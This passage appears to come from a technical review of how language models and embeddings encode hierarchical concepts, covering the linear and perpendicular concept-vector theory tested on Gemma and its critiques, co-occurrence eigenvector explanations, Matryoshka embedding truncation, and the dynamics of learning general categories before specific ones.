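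Unlike a distance, this relation distinguishes parent from child. If we treat mammal as the parent of animal, the dot product is (animal − mammal) · mammal = 4 − 8 = −4, not 0. The theory also does not require a tree. With canine at (2, 0, 0), pet at (0, 2, 0) and dog at (2, 2, 1), dog is a perpendicular refinement of both parents.

To compare dog with eagle, we need a fourth coordinate, which is zero for the five concepts in the table. We put "eagle" at (2, −2, 0, 2√2) and "car" at the origin. We then start from the state (0, 0.25, 0, 0) and add half the animal vector, (1, 0, 0, 0).

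| Word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.5 | 33.6% | 2.5 | 40.8% |
| cat | 0.5 | 33.6% | 2.5 | 40.8% |
| eagle | −0.5 | 12.4% | 1.5 | 15.0% |
| car | 0 | 20.4% | 0 | 3.4% |

All three animals gain 2 points, so "dog" remains e¹ (about 2.7) times as likely as "eagle", while "car" loses most of its probability. Adding half the mammal vector instead would have given "dog" and "cat" 4 points each and "eagle" none.

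### Categories as polytopes

Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a polytope in which each corner is the vector for one member. With four members, the polytope is normally a tetrahedron.

They also proved that the corners must form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent) if, for every possible probability distribution over the members, some state produces it. If three concepts lay on a line instead, no movement along the line could change the probability of one without also changing the odds between the other two. In a triangle, we can move towards one corner at right angles to the opposite side, which leaves those odds unchanged.

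A hierarchy then consists of one polytope for each set of alternatives, with the polytopes in perpendicular subspaces. In the toy example, the mammal–bird polytope is a line segment along the second axis, and the dog–cat polytope is a segment along the third.

### Whitening

Right angles depend on the choice of inner product, which a language model's predictions leave open. Park and colleagues call their choice, which makes independent concepts perpendicular, the causal inner product. To estimate it, they whiten the token vectors γ(y):

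$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma])$$

They subtract the average token vector, then whiten the space by stretching and squeezing it until the token vectors vary equally in every direction. A compensating transformation of the states keeps all the predictions the same. In the whitened space, the ordinary dot product serves as the causal inner product.

In the earlier four-word example, whitening has the same effect as stretching the axes to equal variance. It makes "king" and "queen" perpendicular, which is good if royalty and gender are independent concepts. But it would be worrying if whitening made everything perpendicular.

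Without whitening, the predicted right angles between parents and refinements did not appear in Gemma. Whitening may recover the right geometry, or it may create the right angles itself. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides some independent evidence for the first explanation, reporting that features learned from a model's unembedding vectors were meaningful only after whitening.

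### Tests on Gemma and LLaMA

The main experiments used Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,048-dimensional vectors. For each WordNet synset, Park and colleagues collected the words of that synset and all its descendants, and added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. They repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B, with largely similar results.

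To estimate a concept's vector, they looked for a direction on which the concept's words project far from zero but close to one another. Writing $g_w$ for the vector of a random word from Y(w), they computed

$$\tilde g_w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}(g_w)}{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}(g_w)\rVert}, \qquad \bar\ell_w = \left(\tilde g_w^\top \mathbb{E}(g_w)\right)\tilde g_w$$

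The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The first formula starts from the average word vector and gives less weight to directions in which the concept's words differ. The second sets the length to the words' average projection. Because most concepts have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, the researchers stabilised the covariance with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction. The words' projections varied less with this estimate than with the plain average, which is simpler.

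To test whether such vectors exist, the researchers estimated each one from 70% of the concept's words and projected the other 30% onto it. They scaled the projections so that the theory predicts 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. The held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words fell to around 0. The words of a WordNet category therefore share a direction in Gemma. The test is somewhat easier than it looks, because "dog" can be among the training words and "Dogs" among the held-out ones.

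Another test measured the effect of adding a parent contrast to the state. The table gives the average change in log-odds between pairs of tokens, with the standard deviation across pairs.

| Vector added | Effect on its own contrast | Contrast within the second category | Effect on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
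| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, adding the vector from plant to animal does not change the odds between mammals and reptiles, as the theory predicts. But the theory requires this for every pair, and a standard deviation of 1.22 in log-odds means that the odds for an individual pair typically shift by a factor of about three. The researchers also did not generate any text in this experiment. The change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two token vectors, so it is the same for every input. They estimated the concept vectors from the full word lists, without holding any words out.

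For the right angles, Park and colleagues calculated the cosine between each parent vector and the refinement that leads to its child:

$$\cos\left(\bar\ell_{\text{child}} - \bar\ell_{\text{parent}},\ \bar\ell_{\text{parent}}\right)$$

The values were close to zero across the noun hierarchy, and the verb hierarchy gave a similar picture.

### Bleggs and rubes

A short online post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, applied an early version of the method to categories that should not have this geometry. Its "nonsense" data grouped unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Plots of these groups showed much the same right angles and simplices as the plots of animals. In another plot, words for joy clustered around zero on the axis for sadness, although we might expect opposites to have negative values.

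Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, developed the objection further and reported the same geometry for random, untrained token vectors. They illustrated the reason with a vocabulary of six letters. Suppose that the vectors for a, b, c, d, e and f all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and let "lant" be a kind of blegg whose only member is a. Taking the average of its members as the vector for blegg, we get

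$$\text{blegg} = \tfrac{1}{3}(a+b+c), \qquad \text{blegg}\cdot(\text{lant} - \text{blegg}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

(The average matters because the sum of the three vectors would give 1 − 3 = −2.) The categories are meaningless, yet lant is a perfect perpendicular refinement of blegg. Any other grouping of the letters would have worked equally well.

The toy hierarchy of animals has the same property. If we add "parrot" at (2, −2, 0, −2√2), the vectors for dog, cat, eagle and parrot are all perpendicular to one another. Mammal is the average of dog and cat, bird is the average of eagle and parrot, and animal is the average of all four. If we group dog with eagle instead, their average is (2, 0, √2, √2), which has a squared length of 8 and a dot product of 8 with dog. "Dog or eagle" therefore passes the test as a parent of dog just as well as "mammal" does.

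Whitening pushes real vocabularies towards this situation. If a model had as many dimensions as tokens, whitening without the centring step could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever the model had learned. Gemma has about 125 tokens per dimension, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. But random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so arbitrary hierarchies still pass approximately.

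The simplices are even less informative. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane, and in a space with thousands of dimensions they almost never do. A simplex's size may be more informative than its shape. A reader of the first post repeated the plot with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and still got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than the corners of the animal simplices.

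### The reply, and what survives

In a reply to the first post, Kiho Park pointed out that the plot of joy and sadness contained no estimated vector for joy. When he calculated one from the critics' word lists, its cosine similarity with sadness was 0.22. The cosine between sadness and the difference sadness − joy was 0.68, so sadness did not behave like a parent of joy. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked adequate baselines, and the published paper includes two new ones.

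The first replaced each concept's true parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine then moved far from zero, which Park and colleagues took as evidence that the right angles are not just a product of high dimension. But a random parent produces this shift almost automatically. Suppose the two concepts are unrelated, so that their vectors are perpendicular, and give both vectors length 1. The dot product of (child − parent) with parent is then 0 − 1 = −1, and the difference has length √2, so the cosine is −0.71. Lee and colleagues make essentially the same criticism.

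The calculation also shows a weakness in the simplest version of the objection. Unrelated vectors fail this test because they are perpendicular, and a child's vector passes only if it contains the whole of its parent's vector. In the blegg example, that overlap comes from estimating parent and child from the same letters.

To address this, the researchers ran a second control in which they shuffled the token vectors among the words, so that a category might contain the vectors of "dog", "sandwich" and "running". When they used complete word lists, the shuffled categories still gave cosines near zero, as bleggs do. They then drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so that some words in the child's sample were missing from the parent's. The cosines for the real vectors stayed near zero, but those for the shuffled vectors became clearly negative.

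We can roughly estimate the cosine for shuffled vectors by treating them as random and each concept vector as a plain average. With complete lists, every child word is also in the parent's average, which gives exactly the overlap needed for a cosine of zero. With separate samples, the overlap is too small because only about 70% of the child's sampled words are also in the parent's sample. The expected cosine is then about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.16 if it has four times as many. This agrees with the value of around −0.2 that Park and colleagues discuss.

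The real vectors avoid this shortfall because words in the same category have similar vectors, so a different sample gives nearly the same average. This similarity is a property of the trained model, and whitening alone can't explain it, since the shuffled vectors are whitened too. Some of the similarity may be trivial, however, because "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" probably have similar vectors, so when one is missing from a sample, another can take its place. Shuffling separates these forms, so a better control would keep all the forms of a word together.

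A bigger problem is that a category can pass the test merely because the words within each of its groups resemble one another. If all bird words lie near (2, 0) and all vehicle words near (0, 2), a category of "birds or vehicles" with equal numbers of each has a vector of about (1, 1). The refinement leading to birds is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to that vector. Estimating the vectors from separate samples would not change this, because the words in each group lie close together. Neither of the published controls rules out such a case. The random-parent control keeps each parent's original vector, and shuffling individual words destroys the groups. A much better test of whether real categories fit the geometry better than arbitrary ones would keep the groups intact, place them under arbitrary parents and estimate the parents' vectors afresh.

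The similarity between siblings is more informative than the right angles. Two real categories with the same parent should resemble each other if they share the parent's vector, whereas birds and vehicles in the imaginary case have a cosine similarity of zero. In Gemma, the similarities between concept vectors, including those of siblings, broadly followed distances in WordNet. After shuffling, siblings became nearly perpendicular, and only concepts with shared words, such as parents and their children, remained similar.

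Together with the held-out words, this is good evidence that related categories share a component in Gemma's token vectors. The right angles add little to that evidence. The shared component need not come from anything specific to a language model, since Nava and Wyart found the same parent–child pattern in vectors built only from a model of word co-occurrence.

### Odds, single tokens and the final layer

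The theory gives more direct control over odds than over probabilities. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that a word's probability can change when only the scores of other words change. In the toy space, a state equal to a quarter of the dog vector gives "dog" a probability of 94.8% and "cat", "eagle" and "car" 1.7% each. Moving the state towards cat along the vector cat − dog does not change the score of "car". But halfway along, when "dog" and "cat" have equal scores, the probability of "car" has risen to 6.0%. It returns to 1.7% once "cat" has replaced "dog".

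The 2026 paper reports such leakage in Gemma-3-4B and in an image-text model. When the researchers steered the image-text model from "cat" to "dog", a picture containing both animals temporarily became the top result. They proposed dual steering, which shifts the probability-weighted average of the token vectors instead of the state itself. In their tests, this preserved unrelated predictions better. They concluded that a flat geometry "cannot suffice" to capture the semantic structure of the space. The dot-product relations in the theory of hierarchy still hold, but moving the state in a straight line along one concept's vector can also change other concepts.

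The experiments also cover only part of the noun hierarchy. The researchers tested only concepts with at least 50 single-token words, so the branch under "animal" goes down to groups such as carnivores and odd-toed ungulates but does not include "dog" as a category. Where a concept has several parents in WordNet, they used only one. Each token has a single unembedding vector, so a word with several meanings contributes the same vector to every category it belongs to.

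Concepts with longer names need a different method. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) applied the estimator to mathematical structures such as groups and rings, using a model's internal vectors for texts about each one. The parent vectors were not perpendicular to the refinements that lead to their children. The theory concerns token vectors at the final layer and relies on the softmax that links them to the state, so this result does not refute it. The proofs do not extend to earlier layers, although later studies such as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) have looked for hierarchies there directly.

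## How word statistics produce a coarse-to-fine geometry

The component that related categories share in Gemma's token vectors may come from the model's training text. Words that are close in a taxonomy tend to appear near each other. For example, writing about owls mentions birds more often than furniture. Nava and Wyart built a theory on this tendency, which predicts that the leading principal components of a set of word vectors separate the broadest branches of a hierarchy and later components separate finer ones.

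### From word counts to vectors

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of words i and j, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be the frequencies of the two words. The theory uses the normalised co-occurrence matrix

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

An entry is −2 if the two words never appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as they would by chance, 1 if they appear together three times as often as that, and close to 2 if they appear together far more often still.

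Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec's skip-gram method implicitly factorises a matrix of this kind. Dhruva Karkada and others later showed that a slightly simplified version of word2vec, with one vector per word, approximately solves

$$\min_W \lVert WW^\top - M^\star\rVert_F^2$$

Each row of W is a word's vector, so $WW^\top$ is the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all pairs of word vectors. Training therefore pushes the dot product of two vectors towards the words' normalised co-occurrence. If the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, the best solution keeps the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ with the largest positive eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

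Nava and Wyart counted co-occurrences in the English Wikipedia of November 2023. They kept only WordNet nouns, counted pairs up to 16 positions apart and gave closer pairs more weight. The average entry of $M^\star$ fell roughly exponentially with the number $d$ of WordNet links between two words, with a fitted curve of $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$.

| Links apart (d) | Example | f(d) | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
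|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | flower, flower | 1.967 | about 120 times |
| 1 | plant, flower | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | flower, tree | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | flower, animal | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | flower, bird | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

The signal is weak beyond two links. These values are also averages, and individual pairs can deviate widely from them, as "tennis" and "racket" presumably do. The theory leaves out these deviations and sets every entry to f(d).

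### A seven-word example

In Nava and Wyart's example, "organism" splits into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". An eigenvector assigns a number to each of these seven words. Multiplying the eigenvector by the matrix replaces each number with a weighted sum of all seven, with larger weights for closer words.

To find the split between plants and animals, we give "plant" the number a and "flower" and "tree" the number b. "Animal" gets −a, "bird" and "fish" get −b, and "organism" gets 0.

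1. The new number for "plant" is $(f(0) - f(2))a + 2(f(1) - f(3))b = 1.801a + 1.047b$.
2. The new number for "flower" is $(f(1) - f(3))a + (f(0) + f(2) - 2f(4))b = 0.524a + 2.105b$. "Tree" gets the same number, the animal words get the corresponding negative numbers, and the contributions to "organism" cancel.
3. For an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, these results must equal λa and λb. This requires $\lambda^2 - 3.906\lambda + 3.242 = 0$, and the larger solution is λ ≈ 2.71, with b ≈ 0.87a.

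For the split between "flower" and "tree", we give "flower" 1, "tree" −1 and all other words 0. The new number for "flower" is f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, which is the eigenvalue. Each of the other five words is equally far from "flower" and "tree", so their contributions to its new number, which stays 0, cancel. The split between "bird" and "fish" has the same eigenvalue.

The broad split has the larger eigenvalue because words on the same side reinforce one another. The nearby words "plant" and "tree" add to the contribution from "flower", and the distant animal words subtract little from it. In the narrow split, the only other word involved is a close neighbour with the opposite sign, so it subtracts more.

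The seven eigenvalues are 3.47, 2.71, 1.80, 1.80, 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. All the words have the same sign along the first direction. The fifth direction mostly contrasts "organism" with the four most specific words, so it reflects depth in the hierarchy. If we keep only the first two coordinates of each vector, "flower" and "tree" fall on the same point but remain separate from "bird" and "fish".

Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds whenever f is positive and strictly decreasing and every concept above the lowest level has the same number of children. The leading eigenvalue for a split high in the tree is then at least as large as that for any split lower down. WordNet's branching is irregular, so it can only approximate the condition of equal numbers of children. The theorem covers how much the vectors vary along each direction, not the order in which a network learns the distinctions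 during training.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

For the tests, Nava and Wyart selected 11,735 nouns that each matched a single Gemma token and had one clearly preferred meaning. They reduced WordNet to a tree by keeping one parent per concept, then sampled up to 5,000 subtrees for each root word. Each subtree contains 15 words, with three levels below the root and two children at every branching point.

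They compared the real vectors with the theory by measuring how far the leading eigenvectors of the two Gram matrices span the same space:

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\lVert U_k^\top V_k\rVert_F^2$$

Here $U_k$ contains the top k eigenvectors for the real vectors and $V_k$ the top k from the theory. The result is 1 if they span the same subspace and averages k/15 for a random subspace. Comparing individual eigenvectors would be unreliable because any mixture of two splits with the same eigenvalue is an equally valid eigenvector, and small fluctuations in the counts determine which mixture appears.

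Both the word2vec vectors and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B matched the theory substantially better than two shuffled controls. One control shuffled vectors across the whole vocabulary. The other shuffled the 15 vectors within each subtree, which keeps the same set of vectors but assigns them to the wrong words. Only 21 root words had enough descendants for the three-level test. For the two-level test, 144 did, and most of these also matched the theory better than the within-subtree control.

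Nava and Wyart built their word2vec vectors directly from the top 2,048 eigenvectors of $M^\star$ instead of training word2vec, so the word2vec test is less independent than it sounds and checks only whether real co-occurrence counts resemble the smooth curve. The Gemma result is more informative because the theory was not fitted to that model. It also held when the researchers centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, so whitening can't be the source of the pattern. However, their summary score sums g(k) over all k, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from the broadest split.

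Nava and Wyart also applied Park and colleagues' test for perpendicular refinements to artificial vectors built from the fitted curve alone. The cosines were again close to zero for true parents and far from zero for random ones, although they varied more than Gemma's.

The seven-word tree reproduces this result. If a concept's vector is the average over the word and all its descendants, the cosine is −0.02 for the step from "organism" to "plant" and −0.04 for the step from "plant" to "flower". If we wrongly treat "animal" as the parent of "flower", the cosine is −0.56. But vectors without any hierarchy can also pass this test, as the "bleggs" did. If words co-occurred only with themselves, so that f(d) was 0 for every d above 0, the three cosines would be 0, 0 and −0.5. Nava and Wyart made the test stricter by sampling the words for parent and child separately, but the order of the eigenvalues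 is better evidence of hierarchy. Without co-occurrence between different words, all seven eigenvalues would be 1.967, and no split would come before any other.

### Whether a statistical origin rules out a function

Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation of word vectors may be "useful for function, but is not driven by it". Part of this conclusion is well supported. Co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry, so finding that geometry in a model is not evidence that the model has developed a special mechanism for reasoning about categories.

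The geometry may still have a function, because later layers can use any information the vectors contain, wherever it came from. This seems to happen with the months of the year, which language models place on a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives this circle from the fact that the co-occurrence of two months depends mainly on the time between them. It also cites studies in which language models use such structure for arithmetic on cyclic concepts. Testing whether models also use the geometry of is-a hierarchies requires intervening on the model.

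The claim that function does not drive the geometry is stronger than the experiments support. A language model learns to predict words from their context, and co-occurrence is part of what makes words predictable. If the vectors of all plant words share a component, the model can raise all their scores at once when the text is about plants. Capturing co-occurrence is therefore useful to the model, so explaining the geometry by statistics does not rule out explaining it by function. Nava and Wyart compared a trained model with a theory, but did not change the training text to see whether the geometry changed with it.

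Such an experiment would have to remove more than the sentences that mention both "dog" and "mammal". When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia matrix, 1,000-dimensional word embeddings still arranged the months in a circle, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carried enough information about the time of year. Words such as "fur" and "vet" could preserve a taxonomy in the same way. A more practical test would use nouns that are close in WordNet but rarely co-occur, and distant ones that often do. If co-occurrence shapes the vectors, their similarities should follow the co-occurrence counts rather than the taxonomy.

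The theory also leaves out much of what a language model does. It describes one static vector for each word, whereas a transformer's vectors depend on context. The tests excluded words without a clearly preferred meaning. Karkada and colleagues found that the months' arrangement became more circular across the layers when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month. When Nava and Wyart tested single words in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the vectors matched the theory better than the controls did, but much less closely than Gemma's unembedding vectors. No theory yet explains how transformer training would produce this geometry.

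It is also uncertain how far the unembedding result extends beyond Gemma 2B. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) found that token similarities were highly correlated across model sizes within the GPT-2 family and, for unembedding vectors, within the Llama 3 family. The correlations were low among the Gemma 2 models.

### Training the first dimensions to be sufficient

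Principal components are ordered by variance, but the individual coordinates of an ordinary embedding have no particular order. Matryoshka Representation Learning, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains a network so that the first few coordinates form a usable embedding on their own. Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, introduced it to save computation, because short vectors are cheaper to store and compare. (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same nesting to the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders.)

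For a network F that produces a vector for each input $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the method minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} c_m\, \mathcal{L}\!\left(W^{(m)} F(x_i)_{1:m};\ y_i\right)$$

where $F(x_i)_{1:m}$ is the first m coordinates, $W^{(m)}$ is a linear classifier for that length, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss and $c_m$ is a weight, normally 1. For the image network ResNet-50, the lengths in $\mathcal{M}$ were 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 2,048. The first eight coordinates contribute to all nine losses and the last 1,024 to only one, so training favours putting the most widely useful information first.

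Every length has the same target, one of the 1,000 classes in the image collection ImageNet. The loss contains no broad categories. Any coarse-to-fine order must arise because eight numbers cannot separate 1,000 classes well, and separating two kinds of snake may not be worthwhile at that length.

At every length, the shortened vectors were at least as accurate as those of a separate network trained for that length. A system that started with eight coordinates and added more only when its confidence was low reached 76.3% accuracy with about 37 coordinates on average, while a fixed-length network needed 512. For image search, Kusupati and colleagues used 16 coordinates to select 200 candidates and all 2,048 to rank them. This was as accurate as using the full vectors throughout and about 14 times faster in practice.

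As the vectors became shorter, accuracy on 31 broad categories of classes fell much less than accuracy on the individual classes. With eight coordinates, for example, the network mistook a boa for another snake. Going from 8 to 16 coordinates improved accuracy on garments by up to 11%, but songbirds were already easy to separate with eight.

Kusupati and colleagues took this as evidence that the embedding captures the hierarchy of the labels. But separately trained short vectors showed the same pattern, so the pattern comes from the small number of dimensions rather than from nesting. The comparison also lacks a baseline such as Malashin and colleagues' random groups of classes.

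In *Peeling the Matryoshka*, Kim and Joe (2026) compared text embeddings with taxonomies of Wikipedia and arXiv topics. They shortened the vectors from three Matryoshka models and measured how often a concept's ten nearest neighbours shared its category. The first coordinates did better than the same number chosen at random or taken from the end. The advantage was largest for short vectors.

This shows that training concentrates information about categories in the early coordinates, but not that those coordinates specifically encode broad categories. Kim and Joe's plot compares results at the deepest level of each taxonomy, so the early coordinates are also better at the finest distinctions. Showing a coarse-to-fine order would require the advantage to shift from broad to narrow categories as the vectors grow longer. Kim and Joe also trained a small probe to recover parent–child links from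 one of the models. It used 512 of the 768 coordinates for Wikipedia and all of them for arXiv, so the useful information extended beyond the first few.

### What shorter vectors lose

Embeddings can work well after heavy truncation, even without special training. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) trained five pairs of text encoders that differed only in whether they used the Matryoshka loss. With up to about 80% of the coordinates removed, the ordinary encoders almost always did better than the Matryoshka-trained ones. Matryoshka training helped only beyond that point, though it raised the variance of the early coordinates and so changed how the information was arranged. Because the ordinary encoders also worked well after truncation, an embedding that works well at a quarter of its length need not have a coarse-to-fine order.

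The Matryoshka loss also doesn't guarantee the best order. Before shortening the embeddings, *SpecMRL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rotates them using the eigenvectors of a matrix learned during training, sorted by eigenvalue. The table gives a 0.6-billion-parameter model's average scores on a large benchmark of text-embedding tasks.

| Coordinates kept | Standard Matryoshka | SpecMRL |
|---|---|---|
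| All | 60.97 | 60.94 |
| 1/2 | 60.54 | 61.61 |
| 1/4 | 59.40 | 61.28 |
| 1/8 | 57.88 | 60.46 |
| 1/16 | 54.73 | 58.53 |

At one sixteenth of the length, the standard method lost 6.2 points and SpecMRL lost 2.4. This gap complicates an argument in *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning* (2025) that Matryoshka training effectively extracts ordered eigenfunctions (the counterpart of eigenvectors for functions) and that a procedure similar to principal component analysis could recover the same features from an ordinary network. If standard training already found the best order, explicitly sorting the basis should bring little improvement. When Chen and colleagues took the eigenvectors from the embeddings themselves, which is close to using principal components, the score at one sixteenth of the length was only 55.83, so the directions along which embeddings vary most are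 not necessarily the most useful ones to keep.

The loss also depends on the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that truncation harmed classification least, then clustering, and harmed search and judgements of sentence similarity more. Two of its models classified texts almost as well with eight coordinates (0.2% of the original number) as with all of them. *KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025) found the largest losses in search but only small ones in sentence similarity. In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026), five models kept 94–98% of their search quality at 512 coordinates and 62.5–80.4% at 64.

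A coarse-to-fine order would produce this difference, because a search has to distinguish documents on the same topic, while a classifier often needs only the topic. A general loss of precision would also produce it, because a classifier with a few well-separated categories can tolerate more error than a ranking of thousands of similar documents.

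## Whether networks learn general categories before specific ones

Broad distinctions can dominate the geometry of trained word vectors even if the network did not learn them first. A well-known theory predicts that a simple kind of network does learn them first, provided the data have the right kind of hierarchy. Experiments on language models have mostly reported the same order, but some of their measurements are biased towards that result, whatever the model has learned.

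### Why strong patterns come first

In 2004 Timothy Rogers and James McClelland described a network that learned to predict the properties of plants and animals. Its internal vectors first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived this order mathematically for a simpler network. It receives an item x, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties through two matrices of weights with no nonlinear function between them:

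$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$$

This deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix can, but it learns differently. Saxe and colleagues use singular value decomposition to describe the training data as a sum of patterns. Each pattern links a contrast between items, such as animals versus plants, to the properties that distinguish them, such as moving and having roots. A pattern with a larger singular value s accounts for more of the data.

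Let a be the strength with which the network has learned a pattern so far. During training it changes according to

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

where τ is a constant that grows as the learning rate falls. The factor a is there because gradient descent multiplies the update of each matrix by the weights in the other one. A pattern that starts near zero therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. To get from a small strength ε to within ε of s, it needs a time of about

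$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

The logarithm varies little, so a pattern that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. With a single matrix, the factor a disappears and the time is about τ ln(s/ε), so the network learns all the patterns at nearly the same time.

### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

One of the datasets in the original simulations has four items and seven properties. All four items share one property, the two animals share another, and the two plants share a third. Each item also has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. Counting shared properties gives the singular values up to a common scale.

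1. Each item has three properties. The canary shares two of them with the salmon and one with each plant.
2. For the contrast between animals and plants, we add the canary's overlaps with animals, including itself, and subtract its overlaps with plants. This gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the singular value is the square root, √3.
3. For the contrast between canary and salmon, the result is 3 − 2 = 1. The contrast between oak and rose gives the same value.
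4. For the pattern common to all four items, the result is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7.

The table gives the learning times for τ = 1 and ε = 0.0001.

| Pattern | Singular value | Time with two matrices | Time with one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all items | 2.65 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

At time 2.8, the contrast between animals and plants has reached half its final strength, while the contrast between canary and salmon has reached less than 3% of its final strength.

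The delay causes a temporary error. A network that had fully learned the first two patterns but neither of the narrow ones would give the property of flying a value of 0.5 for both the canary and the salmon, and 0 for the plants. The canary's value rises to 1 and the salmon's falls to 0 only when the network learns the narrow contrast between them. Saxe and colleagues found this error in their simulation and proved that a network with one matrix never goes through such a phase. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that a two-layer linear network trained on hierarchical data from Saxe and colleagues' work also acquired the hierarchy progressively.

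### When the order can change

In their *Supplementary Information*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli considered the general case of properties that pass down a regular tree and have a small chance of reversing at each branch. Items with a more recent common ancestor resemble each other more. They proved that the singular values fall from each level of the tree to the next, so a deep linear network learns the levels in order from the most general to the most specific.

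Other data can reverse the order. Depth makes a network learn stronger contrasts earlier, but the data determine whether the broad or the narrow contrasts are stronger. Suppose a bird and a fish have mostly opposite properties, with a similarity of −0.5, and two kinds of plant do too. Each item has a similarity of 1 with itself, and any animal has a similarity of 0 with any plant. The contrast between animals and plants then has a squared singular value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the contrast between bird and fish has 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the network learns the narrower distinction first. Saxe and colleagues offer such cases as a possible explanation for the advantage of basic-level categories in people.

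The derivation also assumes slow training, small initial weights and inputs that don't already resemble one another. A network that starts with substantial knowledge can behave very differently. Learning general categories before specific ones also doesn't imply that a network represents them in different layers. In deeper linear networks, every layer represents all the distinctions, and only their strength varies between layers.

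### Verb classes in GPT-2

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested whether a language model trained on ordinary text learns general categories before specific ones. They used 450 checkpoints, saved over 400,000 training steps, of a model built like GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Their categories were four classes of verbs. Dative verbs such as "give" take a recipient after "to", while motion verbs such as "go" take a place. Reciprocal verbs such as "speak" take a partner after "with", while verbs such as "spray" and "load" take a substance. They compared only classes that use the same preposition, so the preposition could not explain the differences.

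1. For each verb, they collected real sentences and cut them off where the noun should follow, as in "Toby accordingly goes to the".
2. They averaged the model's predictions for the next word over these sentences, which gave one probability distribution per verb.
3. They compared every pair of verbs by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

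where the entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions that have no words in common.

4. They counted the verbs that were significantly further from the other class than from their own. This measured learning about classes. The average divergence within a class measured learning about individual verbs.

For the dative and motion verbs, differences between classes appeared about 50 steps before differences within each class. For the other two classes, both appeared at the same time. The divergence between dative and motion verbs peaked at step 3,000, but verbs within a class kept moving apart until the end of training.

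Jian and Manning compared GPT-2 with a learner that only counts which words occur near each verb in the training text. In that learner, individual verbs diverged from each other before the classes became distinct. They concluded that GPT-2 is biased towards learning abstractions first.

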